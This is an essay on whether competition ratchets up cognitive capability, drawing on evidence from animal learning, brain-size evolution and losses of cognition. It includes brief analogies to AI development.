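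The drawbacks of learning also depend on how well an animal eats. Flies that adapted to a poor diet over generations evolved to be worse at learning, according to *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008). Laboratory animals are usually well fed, so experiments like the one on wasps may understate these drawbacks in the wild.

The cost of a small improvement, *k*(*c*) in the third premise, therefore depends on the level of capability already reached, how much energy is available, and how efficiently the animal turns that energy into learning. The benefit also varies. *The quick are the dead*, a review of such experiments, reports that large-brained guppies had fewer offspring but survived better when housed with predators. It also reports that male roundworms bred to learn smells better were less active and more likely to die but fathered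 more offspring. In both cases, whether the extra ability was a net benefit would depend on where the animal lived and how it competed.

### Fast learners in the field

In *Fast learning in free-foraging bumble bees is negatively correlated with lifetime resource collection*, Evans, Smith and Raine (2017) tested 85 worker bumblebees that differed naturally in learning ability. They gave the bees a visual learning task in the laboratory, then recorded their foraging outdoors for the rest of their lives. Fast and slow learners gathered food at similar rates, but the fast learners foraged for fewer days and so brought back less in total.

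This does not prove that fast learning shortened their careers, since something else could have caused both. *No Trade-Off between Learning Speed and Associative Flexibility in Bumblebees* also mentions an earlier study, which found that colonies of fast learners did better at foraging. The paper itself tested another suspected drawback, that fast learners might be slow to adapt when conditions change, and found no sign of it.

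Madden and colleagues trained 154 pheasant chicks to associate a cue with food, then reversed the association and measured how quickly each bird adjusted. They released the birds and tracked their survival to about four months. In *The quick are the dead*, they report that birds slow to reverse the association survived better. The relationship between survival and speed at learning the original association depended on the bird's weight.

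The researchers favor a behavioral explanation, though they did not measure how much energy fast and slow learners used. The birds lived on managed land with plentiful food in predictable places, so a pheasant could do well by returning to the same feeder. One that readily tried alternatives would cover more ground and meet more predators. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but if it is correct, more food would not have saved the flexible birds. Trying alternatives would have been worth the risk only where feeders moved or ran out.

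## When animal lineages gained or kept costly cognition

Whether flexibility is a net benefit to an animal like the pheasant depends on how its surroundings change. Biologists who study the evolution of learning have a rule for which kinds of change make the benefits of learning outweigh its drawbacks.

### Which kinds of change reward learning

The biologist David Stephens argued in 1991 that natural selection favors learning when the world changes between generations but is predictable within an animal's lifetime. If the same food is always safe, an animal can inherit the right preference and doesn't need to learn it. If safe foods turn poisonous from one day to the next, what an animal learned yesterday doesn't help it today. Learning is useful between these extremes, where an inherited preference would often be wrong but a young animal can find out what works and use that knowledge for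 the rest of its life.

For a choice between two actions, let *f* be the chance that the usually better action is the better one this time, and let *r* be the chance that an animal's experience points to the better action. Always taking the usual action is right with probability *f*, and following experience is right with probability *r*. Learning is therefore worthwhile when *r* exceeds *f* by enough to make up for the resources learning uses. If *f* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.9, a learner makes three more correct choices in every ten. If *f* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.8, it makes one fewer, so learning would be a mistake even if it used no resources. Experience then correctly favors the unusual action with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and wrongly favors it with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so even a perfect reasoner would stick to the usual action.

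Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, a thesis that Stephens supervised, describes two tests of these ideas on evolving fruit flies. The first ran for 30 generations and varied how reliable experience was and how fixed the best action was. As the theory predicts, the interaction of the two determined whether learning or non-learning evolved. The second ran for 40 generations and varied the reliability of smells and colors separately. Flies from populations with reliable smells learned better about smells than about colors, and the reverse was true where colors were reliable. The ability that evolved was at least partly specialized, which is a problem for the premise that selection favors general capability.

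Another experiment complicates Stephens's rule. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, selected flies for laying their eggs on one of two media, orange or pineapple. The same medium was the better choice in every generation, so by the rule the flies had no need to learn. Yet populations that had the opportunity to learn which medium to avoid evolved better learning. A likely reason is that the rule compares fully evolved strategies, whereas a population whose inherited preferences are still poor can benefit from learning until those preferences improve. The opportunity to learn also strengthened the inherited preference that evolved for pineapple and weakened the one for orange.

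Direct tests like these are still rare. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, report a consensus that the predictability and timescale of change matter, but note that "change" has different meanings in different models.

Simulations can vary the conditions much more widely. Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, simulated populations of 1,000 animals, each with a ten-node neural network that estimated the quality of food from a cue such as its color. The animals could spend the first part of their lives learning and spent the rest choosing among five food items at a time. Those that gathered more energy had more offspring. When the link between cues and quality shifted slightly once every 100 generations, animals that never learned chose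 as well as learners did and gathered more energy, because they spent no time learning. When the link shifted a lot in every generation, animals that never learned did no better than animals choosing at random.

When the length of the learning period could itself evolve, it settled at around 17 of the 500 time steps in a life if the environment changed every generation, and often fell toward zero if changes were small and rare. Each extra step of learning improved the animals' choices by less, and beyond some point the improvement no longer made up for the lost foraging time. A more changeable environment made learning more likely to persist, but where it did, its duration hardly depended on how often or how much the environment changed. This is the pattern in which competition raises a population to some level *c*\* and holds it there.

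In each of these runs, 1,000 animals competed under the same rules for 1,000 places in the next generation. Learning persisted in some runs and disappeared in others because the environments differed. However, the model leaves out arms races, since no animal could take another's food or outwit it.

Learning was also hard to evolve from scratch. A random network gains little from learning, so the learning period could shrink to nothing before the network had evolved to use it. Kozielska and Weissing avoided this by fixing the period at 20 steps for the first 10,000 generations. No one fixes the learning period in nature, but AI developers can do something similar by funding a method before it yields benefits.

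### Large brains in changeable places

The cognitive buffer hypothesis applies similar reasoning to whole brains. It holds that a large brain protects an animal against change by letting it work out responses to problems its ancestors never met. Daniel Sol and colleagues tested this in 2005 with records of more than 600 cases of people introducing birds to new regions. Species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* cites similar results for mammals and for reptiles and amphibians, and adds that large-brained birds and primates have more stable populations.

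All of these findings are correlations between species. The introductions are the most persuasive evidence because people decided where the birds went. But people did not pick the species at random, and may have favored ones that were hardy or easy to keep.

In 2019 Trevor Fristoe and Carlos Botero compared 2,062 bird species and found two strategies in the habitats with the most variable and unpredictable temperatures. Some birds there have large brains and flexible behavior, while others have small brains and large bodies, eat food that is plentiful but hard to digest, and produce many young. The small-brained birds withstand a bad winter or recover from its losses by breeding fast. This result is hard to reconcile with the ratchet claim, because the same conditions support both kinds of birds and the comparison gives no sign that the large-brained ones are driving the others out.

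The direction of cause is uncertain too. Fristoe, Botero and Andrew Iwaniuk argued in 2017 that large brains helped birds colonize variable habitats. If that is right, some lineages had large brains before they encountered the habitats that seem to explain them, and something else must have favored those brains.

Ferran Sayol and colleagues (2018) compared more than 1,900 bird species and found that island birds have larger brains for their size than their mainland relatives. The difference mainly evolved after the birds reached the islands, so it isn't just that large-brained birds are better colonists. Competition with other species probably doesn't explain it, because islands usually have fewer competing species than the mainland. Island birds can't easily leave when food runs short, which may make flexible behavior more valuable, although they may also compete harder with members of their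 own species.

### Affording a brain before it is useful

A young animal must grow its brain before the brain helps much in finding food. *Extended parental provisioning* calls this the bootstrapping problem and argues that parents solve it by supplying the energy through eggs, the womb, milk or food. Similarly, somebody has to pay to train a new AI model before it earns anything.

Comparisons across several groups of animals fit the idea. Michael Griesser, who co-wrote the review, and colleagues examined 1,176 bird species and found that long parental provisioning and large adult brains had evolved together. Birds that hatch helpless and rely on their parents for food end up with larger brains for their size than birds that feed themselves from the start, as ducklings do. Mammals tend to have larger brains where fathers or other helpers carry or feed the young, and the association is stronger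 for fathers than for other helpers. Among sharks and their relatives, species that nourish their young beyond the yolk have larger brains, except in the very largest species.

These are also correlations, and large brains may improve parenting as well as depend on it. But the growth of individual animals also supports the link between parental provisioning and brain size. Across vertebrates, the brain grows rapidly while parents provide the energy for it, and its growth slows sharply once the young are on their own. The review suggests that lineages without extended provisioning may remain stuck in niches that require little cognition. More intense competition would not free them, because an animal that starves while growing a better brain cannot benefit from it.

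The bird data also weaken the older social brain hypothesis, which holds that large brains evolved because group life requires animals to keep track of allies, rivals and who owes what to whom. Once Griesser and colleagues accounted for parental provisioning, brain size had almost no connection with group size, the duration of social bonds or ecological niche. Behaviors that directly affect an animal's energy supply, such as long-distance migration, still mattered. The review suggests that provisioning and social life may draw on the same abilities, with provisioning easier to measure, or that researchers may have concentrated on group size mainly because they had data on it.

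Alex DeCasien and colleagues (2017) reached a similar conclusion about primates, the main subject of the social account. Across more than 140 species, diet predicted brain size, but measures of social life did not. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters. Eating fruit may favor intelligence because an animal has to remember where and when fruit ripens, or fruit may just supply more energy than leaves do. The correlation doesn't show which explanation is right, and it doesn't rule out social causes altogether, because group size is a crude measure of how much thinking group life requires.

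The provisioning account does give the ratchet claim some support on generality. A brain has to help obtain the energy it uses, and it also has to improve survival or reproduction enough to justify that use. The review argues that broad abilities, such as general intelligence and self-control, are more likely to do both than narrow ones. Selection for larger brains should therefore be easier when the abilities they provide are general. This argument is theoretical, and the review acknowledges that biologists have hardly studied how far the abilities overlap.

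### What rivals add

Change, diet and parental care can all favor cognition even when animals aren't competing to outwit each other. In one episode in the fossil record, though, growing competition may have favored larger brains. Ornella Bertrand and colleagues (2022) scanned the skulls of mammals that lived after the mass extinction 66 million years ago, which killed all the dinosaurs except birds. At first, the mammals' brains became smaller relative to their bodies, because their bodies grew faster. Later, in the Eocene epoch, several lineages independently evolved much larger brains, mostly because the regions that process the senses grew.

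The researchers think the survivors first filled empty niches, where being big was enough, and that brains grew once ecosystems had filled up and competition had intensified. This explanation would support the ratchet claim, but skulls can only show when brains grew. They don't measure how hard the animals competed, and climate and vegetation were also changing. If competition was the cause, it took roughly ten million years to have this effect, and growth in sensory regions may not mean greater general ability.

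Laboratory populations allow a cleaner test because an experimenter can remove one form of competition and keep most other conditions the same. Hollis and Kawecki did this with fruit flies in *Male cognitive performance declines in the absence of sexual selection*. In three populations, they paired each female with one randomly chosen male, so males never competed for mates and females never chose. In three others, groups of five males and five females mixed freely. After about 100 generations, they taught flies to associate a smell with a mechanical shock. Males from the monogamous populations averaged a learning score of 0.17, compared with 0.42 for males from the populations with competition.

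The loss affected mating when courtship was complicated. Both kinds of male mated equally quickly when alone with one receptive female. When the researchers added five females that had already mated and were likely to refuse, the typical monogamous male took 19 minutes longer to mate than the typical competing male. After 20 minutes, 88% of the competing males were courting the receptive female, compared with 62% of the monogamous males.

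This is good evidence that competition can maintain a cognitive ability, but only males showed the effect. Females from the monogamous populations learned as well as other females. Hollis and Kawecki suggest that learning may have helped females compete for food or places to lay eggs, or that it may be less of a burden on them. The monogamous populations also had a higher net reproductive output than the competing ones.

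The experiment cannot show why the males got worse. Selection may have reduced an ability whose drawbacks now outweighed its benefits, or harmful mutations may have accumulated once selection stopped removing them. Some gene variants that impair learning in males might also benefit females.

The fruit fly result does not extend easily to other animals. Among bats and primates, species with less competition between males for mates tend to put more energy into their brains. One explanation is that living in a lasting pair is mentally demanding, and another is that males in less competitive species can put less energy into their testes. In the Science News article *Rivalry helps fruit flies maintain brainpower*, Brian Hollis called the flies' arrangement a "caricature" of monogamy, and the anthropologist Michael Schillaci doubted that it reveals much about primates. Competition between males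 favors cognition only if cognition helps them win, and in many species size or sperm production may matter more.

Studies of individual birds disagree in much the same way about whether more capable animals reproduce more. *An integrative measure of cognitive performance* found that male budgerigars with higher overall scores across several cognitive tasks fledged more young. In *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, Soravia, Ashton and colleagues (2022) used ten years of breeding records from a wild bird species and found that lower-scoring individuals produced more fledglings a year. Both results are correlational, but together they suggest that the slope of fitness against general ability, which determines the effect of selection in the Price equation, can be positive in one population and negative in another.

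### Cooperation, cheating and the human brain

Human brains are about three times the size of those of our australopithecine ancestors, so any general account of brain growth has to explain them. Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner (2018) built a model that predicts the brain and body sizes people should evolve, given the measured energy needs of brain tissue and some mix of challenges. These challenges can be ecological, where a person faces the environment alone, as in finding food; cooperative, where people face the environment together; or competitive, between individuals or between groups.

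The model produced brains and bodies of human size when 60% of the challenges were ecological, 30% were cooperative and 10% involved competition between groups. Competition between individuals was unimportant. These percentages are the settings that made the model match modern humans, and nobody has measured them in our ancestors' lives. A model with different assumptions about how skill turns into energy might need a different mix. Still, the result shows that, in theory, a very large brain can evolve with little competition.

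Rivalry played a larger part in a model by Luke McNally and colleagues (2012), although the model began with cooperation. Simulated neural networks repeatedly played two games in which a player could cooperate with its partner or exploit it. Mutations could add nodes to a network, and more nodes represented greater intelligence. McNally told Scientific American that selection for intelligence was strongest when a society began moving from low cooperation to high. A "Machiavellian arms race" followed as some networks evolved ways to freeload, which put pressure on the others to respond.

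Cooperation and competition can't be neatly separated in this model. Cooperation created gains worth stealing, and the risk of theft made it valuable to tell a good partner from a bad one. Intelligence would bring little benefit in a population of unconditional cheats, since the best reply to a partner who always cheats never changes. If selection for intelligence peaks while cooperation is spreading, it presumably weakens once most players cooperate or most cheat, unless new ways of cheating keep appearing.

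dos Santos and West (2018), in *The coevolution of cooperation and cognition in humans*, propose a different order of events. Cooperation first evolved because its benefits went to relatives. Better cognition then raised the returns from cooperating, which could explain why people continued to cooperate as their groups grew to include many who were unrelated. In this account intelligence spreads because it makes joint work more productive, and outwitting others is not essential.

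Brains might even have grown without selection favoring larger brains directly. In a 2024 model that reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven human ancestors and relatives, González-Forero found no direct selection for brain size. Brains grew because their size was genetically correlated with the number of ovarian follicles close to releasing an egg, and so with fertility. That correlation arose when individuals faced a difficult environment and had a culture that seemed to accumulate knowledge, among other conditions. A trait can therefore be more common among the winners of a competition without having helped them win.

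In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) describe five ways of organizing a nervous system, from the diffuse nerve net of a hydra to the human brain, and argue that each new design made new kinds of cognition possible. For example, signals in a flatworm mostly run straight from sensing to movement, while signals in an insect loop back through the brain. These loops keep information active for a while, so an insect can learn connections between events that happen at different times.

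Natural selection cannot favor a design for what it will make possible millions of years later, so each one must have been useful immediately. Barron and colleagues propose that the immediate benefit was often mundane, such as running more efficiently or continuing to work when parts fail. If they are right, competition that rewards only efficient and dependable operation can occasionally lead to greater capability, but only when the more efficient design also happens to be able to do more.

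## When animal lineages lost costly cognition

The ratchet claim holds only if later systems keep the gains of earlier ones. Many animal lineages lost such gains. Some have smaller brains than their ancestors, and in a few the adults have no brain. These losses count most heavily against the claim if they happened while competition was strong. If rivals were scarce, a defender can reply that the claim does not apply to animals facing little competition.

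### Why spare capacity disappears

An unused ability might last indefinitely if it took no resources to maintain. In *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007) measured how much energy single nerve cells use. They recorded from light-sensing cells in the eyes of four fly species while a light flickered, then calculated how much information each cell transmitted and how much energy it used. In bright light, a flesh fly's cell transmitted about 1,130 bits per second, less than six times the fruit fly's rate of about 200. In darkness, with nothing to transmit, the flesh fly's cell used about 20 times as much energy as the fruit fly's.

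The high-capacity cells also used more energy for each bit they sent. The researchers compare them to sports cars, which burn more fuel than ordinary cars even in slow traffic. They measured only one type of cell but think many others face the same physical limits. If so, an animal that no longer needs a high-performance nervous system can save a lot of energy by evolving a lower-performance one. Mutations can also accumulate and degrade an unused ability, even if keeping it has no disadvantage.

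### Parasites and settled animals

Barnacles of the genus *Sacculina* parasitize crabs. According to Nautilus, a larva swims freely, develops a small brain and uses it to choose a crab and search its body for a good place to attach. (A male has to find a crab that already carries a virgin female.) The larva then turns into something like a syringe and injects a mass of cells, leaving its brain behind. A female's cells spread through the crab like roots and produce young. The ancestors of these barnacles lived freely and kept their brains as adults.

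The larvae still have brains, so a general shortage of energy or lack of competition would not explain why only the adults lost theirs. The larvae presumably compete for a limited number of crabs, and those that search well are more likely to find one. Once a larva has infected a crab, the crab finds the food and avoids the predators, and the parasite outcompetes others by producing more young. This account is inferred from the life cycle, not from measurements of how hard the adults compete, but it suggests that competing animals can lose their brains if having one no longer affects which of them wins.

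Tapeworms, which evolved from free-living worms, also became simpler as they adapted to life inside a host. Myxozoans, microscopic parasites that live in water, descend from animals resembling jellyfish, but they have a much simpler nervous system and have lost many of the genes for building one. Losing genes is more serious than losing tissue, because myxozoans no longer have the instructions for making their ancestors' nerves, even if those nerves would benefit them.

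Animals that settle in one place can also manage with less cognition. Clams and oysters have lost the heads that their snail-like ancestors had when they grazed along the seabed. A settled animal may still have to compete fiercely for space, but fast growth and a firm grip probably help it more than a good memory. Life underground seems to have a milder effect. In *The impact of locomotion on the brain evolution of squirrels*, burrowing species had smaller brains for their body size than species that climb or glide among trees, perhaps because moving through branches requires more processing.

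A young sea squirt swims like a tadpole, then attaches itself to a surface and digests much of its larval brain. According to Nautilus, it then grows a new and larger one, so sea squirts don't belong on this list, despite the popular story that they eat their brains because they no longer need to think.

### Poor food and thin air

Koalas have smaller and smoother brains than kangaroos and wallabies. They live mainly on eucalyptus leaves, which are toxic and contain few nutrients, and they sleep for up to 22 hours a day. The diet may be too poor to support a larger brain, or sitting in a tree full of food may not require one. The koala's case doesn't show which explanation is right. Nobody has formally tested koala cognition, though the neuroscientist Ken Ashwell told Nautilus that the animal's behavior is evidence enough.

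Mountain rodents give better evidence because researchers have bred some of them in a laboratory. At high altitude, a small mammal has to burn more fuel to stay warm and has less oxygen to burn it with. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* (Nengovhela, Ivy and colleagues, 2023) compares 113 skulls from three groups of rodents. In North American deer mice and African laminate-toothed rats, highland animals had smaller braincases than lowland animals with skulls of the same length. The third group showed no significant difference, but it contained only 11 skulls.

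Some of the deer mice had grown up at sea level on the same diet, with parents from either 4,350 or 430 meters. Highland and lowland mice differed more in this group than in the wild, so the difference is probably genetic. Wild highland mice had larger braincases than their laboratory-born relatives, possibly because thin air makes the brain swell, so the mountain environment partly hid the evolved difference.

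The pattern may not be widespread. When the researchers compared average values for all 11 species, those from alpine habitats did not differ from the rest, and birds at high altitude tend to have larger brains. The researchers also did not measure competition, but their explanation is that the same brain became harder to supply, which does not require competition to have weakened.

### *Myotragus* and other island mammals

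*Myotragus balearicus* was a goat-like animal about 50 centimeters tall at the shoulder. It lived on the Mediterranean islands of Mallorca and Menorca and died out within the last 12,000 years, probably because people arrived. According to *Body Shape and Life Style of the Extinct Balearic Dormouse Hypnomys*, its lineage had by then spent more than five million years in isolation, without mammalian predators or other large plant-eaters. During that time its body and brain shrank.

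Biologists often say that the brain of *Myotragus* was half the expected size, but the true reduction may be much smaller. Vincent and Bertrand (2025) cite an older estimate of a 45 to 50% reduction and a recent one of only 17%. The recent estimate is based on a comparison with mainland relatives from the Late Miocene, around the time the ancestors of *Myotragus* reached Mallorca. If mainland brains have grown since then, comparing *Myotragus* with living species exaggerates how much the island lineage lost.

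*Virtual endocast of the Late Miocene Hoplitomeryx matthei* (Orgebin, van der Geer and colleagues, 2025) gives *Myotragus* a brain quotient of 0.44, meaning that its brain was 44% of the size a standard formula predicts for an even-toed hoofed mammal of its weight. But the argali, a wild sheep that lives on the Asian mainland, has a quotient of only 0.63. The quotient for *Myotragus* is about 30% lower than that, which is still a large gap.

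Researchers disagree about whether competition was weak on the islands. Orgebin and colleagues suggest that competition, predation and shortage of resources had all eased. Niven and colleagues attribute the smaller brain to less predation combined with more competition for scarce food. The second account seems more likely, because without predators the animals would have multiplied until food ran short and then competed with one another for it. *Myotragus* also evolved slow growth, late maturity and a long life, which *First Fossil Evidence for the Advance of Replacement Teeth* links to limited resources.

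If that account is right, *Myotragus* is a strong counterexample to the ratchet claim. The animals competed intensely, but a cleverer one could not increase the supply of plants, while one that needed less food was more likely to survive a bad season. The evidence for crowding is indirect, though, because herds of an extinct animal can't be counted.

Evidence from other islands suggests that predators and rival species help to maintain brains. *Hoplitomeryx*, a ruminant, lived on what was then an island in southern Italy, alongside close relatives that competed for food, crocodiles, a giant eagle and a giant barn owl. Its quotient was 0.68, and its brain shows none of the shrinkage in the areas for vision and smell that *Myotragus* underwent. A small deer on Crete, where related species also lived side by side, lost an estimated 13 to 22%. This comparison supports a weaker form of the ratchet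 claim, in which certain kinds of rivals keep cognition useful, but it involves only a few islands, and Orgebin and colleagues call their explanation largely untested.

Some island animals, including birds and most of the foxes on California's Channel Islands, have larger brains for their size than their mainland relatives. Schoenberger, Wang and Edmands (2025), in *Increased brain size of the dwarf Channel Island fox*, compared 287 skulls of island foxes and their mainland relatives. The island foxes are about a third smaller, but on five of the six islands their brains are larger relative to body size. The exception is San Nicolas, the most remote island and the second smallest, where the researchers think food is especially limited.

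### Bats and the other uses of energy

Bats make up about a fifth of all mammal species and live on every continent except Antarctica, so they are hardly a sheltered group. In *Bigger is not always better* (2005), Safi, Seid and Dechmann estimated the brain size of their common ancestor and traced how brain size changed in its descendants. According to the science writer Carl Zimmer in *Look up in the sky flying hobbits*, they compared 104 species and found that the ancestor's brain was about average for a bat today. Lineages that hunt among foliage evolved broad wings, agile flight and larger brains, while those that hunt in the open evolved smaller brains and narrow wings that use less energy.

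Both kinds of bat succeeded under competition. In open air, energy-efficient flight apparently mattered more than the ability to process a cluttered scene. Long journeys seem to have a similar effect. McGuire and Ratcliffe found in *Light enough to travel* (2010) that migratory bats have smaller brains for their size than bats that stay put. *Evolutionary Divergence in Brain Size between Migratory and Resident Birds* concludes that, among songbirds and their relatives, large-brained residents most likely took up migration first and evolved smaller brains afterward.

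Sexual competition among bats is an even clearer case of strong competition over something other than cognition. When a female mates with several males, their sperm compete to fertilize her eggs, and a male with larger testes can produce more sperm. *Mating system and brain size in bats* (Pitnick, Jones and Wilkinson, 2005) covers 334 species, in which testes range from 0.12% to 8.4% of body weight. Species with promiscuous females had larger testes and smaller brains. In one species the testes weigh about twice as much as the brain. When each female had only one mate, brain size did not depend on whether males had one mate or several.

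The link between testis size and brain size is weak. After Pitnick and colleagues allowed for shared ancestry, testis size accounted for only 8% of the variation in relative brain size. The result for the neocortex, the part most often associated with complex cognition, was not significant. They favor an energy trade-off as the explanation but mention that some genes affect both organs, which could also produce the pattern. Even so, the pattern is the opposite of what Hollis and Kawecki found in fruit flies, whose males learned worse without competition for mates.

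### Pigs on the farm and in the wild

Farm animals depend on people for food and protection, and people decide which ones breed. Biologists have long regarded the pig as the extreme case of brain reduction under domestication, with a brain 30 to 40% smaller than a wild boar's. Cucchi, Neaux and colleagues (2024), in *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation*, scanned 92 adult skulls and found a reduction of about 18% in pigs from mainland Europe and Britain. Direct comparisons between hunted boars and these breeds showed no statistically significant difference, although an analysis of all the breeds together found a small effect.

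Captivity alone does not seem to stunt a boar's brain. The researchers also studied 22 wild boars caught at six months old and raised in captivity until they were about two. The typical captive animal's brain was 6% larger than a hunted boar's, a difference that could be due to chance. Plentiful food and contact with keepers may have made up for having less to do. So if pigs do have smaller brains than boars, the cause is probably inherited.

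Feral pigs can be used to test whether natural competition restores the brain size lost in domestication. Cucchi and colleagues found that the feral pigs of northern Australia had brains 14% smaller than those of wild boars and no larger than those of farm pigs. They had expected larger brains, because the pigs had spent about two centuries finding their own food in difficult country. Drought and starvation kill many of these pigs, which may have favored animals with smaller bodies and brains. However, the population's founders came from Asia as well as Europe, so European farm pigs may not represent them well.

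Cucchi and colleagues cite studies in which feral mink and Australian dingoes did evolve back toward larger brains, and feral pigs in Sardinia have larger brains than the island's wild boars. Returning to the wild can thus raise brain size, lower it or leave it unchanged, and the food supply may matter as much as the difficulty of the problems an animal faces.

### Shrews that save energy and recover

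Some shrews, stoats and moles save energy by shrinking their brains in autumn and regrowing them in spring, so the loss isn't permanent. *Geographic patterns in seasonal changes of body mass, skull, and brain size* counts 16 mammal species with seasonal changes in the brain or braincase, ten of them shrews. *Profound seasonal shrinking and regrowth of the ossified braincase* (Dechmann, LaPoint and colleagues, 2017) describes even the bone shrinking and regrowing in mammals that are only distantly related but live similar lives, which suggests that the trait evolved more than once.

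White-toothed shrews mostly lack this seasonal brain shrinkage, although the cortex thins slightly in winter in captive Etruscan shrews. They use less energy for their size than the shrews with large seasonal changes, and they can save more by entering torpor, a state in which body temperature and activity fall. They therefore have less need to save energy by shrinking their brains.

The shrew can regrow the brain tissue it loses because it keeps the genetic instructions for a full-sized brain. A stored AI model is more like the shrew than the myxozoan, which lost the instructions too. But the shrew regrows its brain because a larger one is worth having again in spring. Similarly, a company that archives an expensive model will return to it only if customers start to need what it can do.

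### Brain size, ability and the wider trend

Most of this evidence concerns brain size, and a smaller brain is not always less capable. *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains*, a comparison of African mole-rats, notes that a brain can gain processing power by packing its neurons more densely. Bats with reduced brains still hunt well. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human relative from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, yet archaeologists have found sophisticated stone tools on the island. Zimmer suggests that its brain could have shrunk while keeping the circuits needed to make such tools.

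Brain size can also hide losses. The blind mole rat, which lives in the dark, has lost much of the brain circuitry for vision, yet Nengovhela and colleagues list it among the rodents with enlarged brains. An animal can lose one ability while others grow, which would count against a ratchet for each separate skill but not necessarily against one for general capability. Because rewiring can't make up for a missing brain, the parasites and the headless bivalves are safer evidence of a general loss.

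A defender of the ratchet claim might answer that these cases are exceptions to a general rise. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (Venditti, Baker and Barton, 2024) used data on 1,504 mammals to test a rule paleontologists once proposed, that mammal brains grow relative to bodies over time. Mammals as a whole did show an upward trend, but primates, carnivores and rodents produced all of it. The remaining orders showed no significant trend in either direction. Their brains may still have grown or shrunk, but the changes did not add up to a consistent rise.

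Primates come closest to what the ratchet claim predicts. Their brains grew on more than 80% of the branches of their family tree, and brain size relative to body size kept rising for over 55 million years. Venditti and colleagues do not know what set primates apart, but list diet, social life, longer maternal investment and the use of hands guided by eyesight as candidates. Competition alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the orders without a trend also had plenty of it.

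## A rising maximum and a rising average

Primates evolved some of the largest brains on Earth, while most orders of mammals showed no trend in brain size. Life as a whole shows a similar pattern. The first organisms were single cells, and the most complex ones today include whales and people, but bacteria are still the most common form of life. Someone who looks only at the most complex organism of each period sees steady progress, even though most organisms have stayed simple.

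### Gould's wall

The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* (1994) that the maximum complexity of life can rise without any general tendency toward complexity. For reasons of chemistry and physics, life began close to the lowest complexity an organism can have, which Gould called the "left wall", so there was room to move only toward greater complexity. Occasionally a lineage became more complex and extended the range. Others became simpler, but they stayed within the existing range. The familiar sequence from trilobite to fish to dinosaur to human is a list of distantly related animals that were each the most complex so far, rather than a line of descent.

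A small example shows how strong this effect is. Suppose 1,024 lineages start at level 1, the simplest possible. In each round, every lineage has an even chance of moving up or down one level, except that a lineage at level 1 stays there if it would have moved down. After ten rounds, the expected numbers are:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
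| Lineages | 252 | 210 | 210 | 120 | 120 | 45 | 45 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The maximum has gone from 1 to 11 and the average from 1 to about 3.1, although nothing favored complexity. Level 1 is still the most common. The average keeps rising, but more and more slowly, and reaches only about 5.6 after forty rounds. So neither a rising maximum nor a rising average proves selection for complexity.

If the same lineages start at level 20 instead, none can reach the wall in ten rounds. About 386 end up higher than they began, 386 lower and 252 back at level 20. The average doesn't change, so the wall caused the entire rise in the first case.

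### McShea's tests

Another paleontologist, Daniel McShea, called such trends passive and distinguished them from driven trends, in which most lineages tend to move the same way. The distinction matters for forecasting because in a passive trend, a lineage already far from the wall is as likely to lose complexity as to gain more. McShea and others developed several ways to tell the two kinds of trend apart.

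One way to tell a driven trend from a passive one is to look at the minimum. If each lineage in the example had a 75% chance of moving up, only about 19 would be at level 1 after ten rounds, and that number would keep falling. A driven trend should therefore eventually empty the bottom of the range. Simple organisms such as bacteria are still everywhere, which suggests that the trend for life as a whole is passive.

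However, this test can miss a driven trend. Larry Yaeger, who studies simulated evolution, points out in *How evolution guides complexity* (2009) that complex organisms need not displace simple ones. Animals give bacteria a place to live, so the number of bacteria could grow even if selection strongly favored complexity among animals. Yaeger notes that McShea's best-known model works as if half of all new species drove their parent species extinct. Without that feature, the minimum hardly rises even when the trend is driven. By the same reasoning, the survival of cheap, simple AI systems would not rule out that competition makes the best ones more capable.

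A better test is to follow lineages that start well away from the wall. If moves up and down are equally likely, as many lineages end lower as higher. With a 75% chance of moving up, about 944 of the 1,024 lineages that start at level 20 end higher and about 20 end lower. Gould cites the first two studies of this kind, McShea's on the backbones of mammals and George Boyajian's on the seams in ammonite shells. Neither found a tendency toward complexity, though Gould admitted that two cases were too few to generalize from.

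The most direct test compares ancestors with their own descendants, but its result also depends on the starting point. *Evolutionary Trends*, a review of the subject, notes that an extremely simple ancestor will very likely have more complex descendants whether the trend is passive or driven.

Selection can be at work even when a trend is passive. It may push one lineage toward a larger brain and another toward a smaller one, and the two effects can cancel out. *Evolutionary Trends* describes this case, in which selection drives every lineage but the overall trend is passive.

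### The tests applied to brains

The smallest mammal brains give little support to the Marsh–Lartet rule, the old claim that mammals' brains grow relative to their bodies over evolutionary time. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, the earliest mammals were small-brained animals resembling shrews, and brains today range from less than 0.1 grams in the Etruscan shrew to more than 9 kilograms in the sperm whale. The maximum rose enormously, but tiny brains persisted. This comparison is crude, though, because brain size largely follows body size.

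Venditti and colleagues allowed for body size and used a method that comes closer to comparing ancestors with descendants. They estimated how fast relative brain size had changed on each branch of the mammal family tree, then added up the change along the path leading to each species. If the changes had no preferred direction, the species that changed most should have no larger brains, on average, than the others. In primates, carnivores and rodents, those species did have larger brains, which indicates a driven trend. The researchers found no upward trend in other orders. They also ruled out shrinking bodies as the main reason for primates' relatively large brains. However, the ancestral values are reconstructions and depend on the model.

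Elsewhere the pattern was closer to Gould's. *Testing hypotheses of marsupial brain size variation*, for example, found that an undirected random walk best described brain evolution in American marsupials. In Australian marsupials, brain size changed quickly at first and then slowed down.

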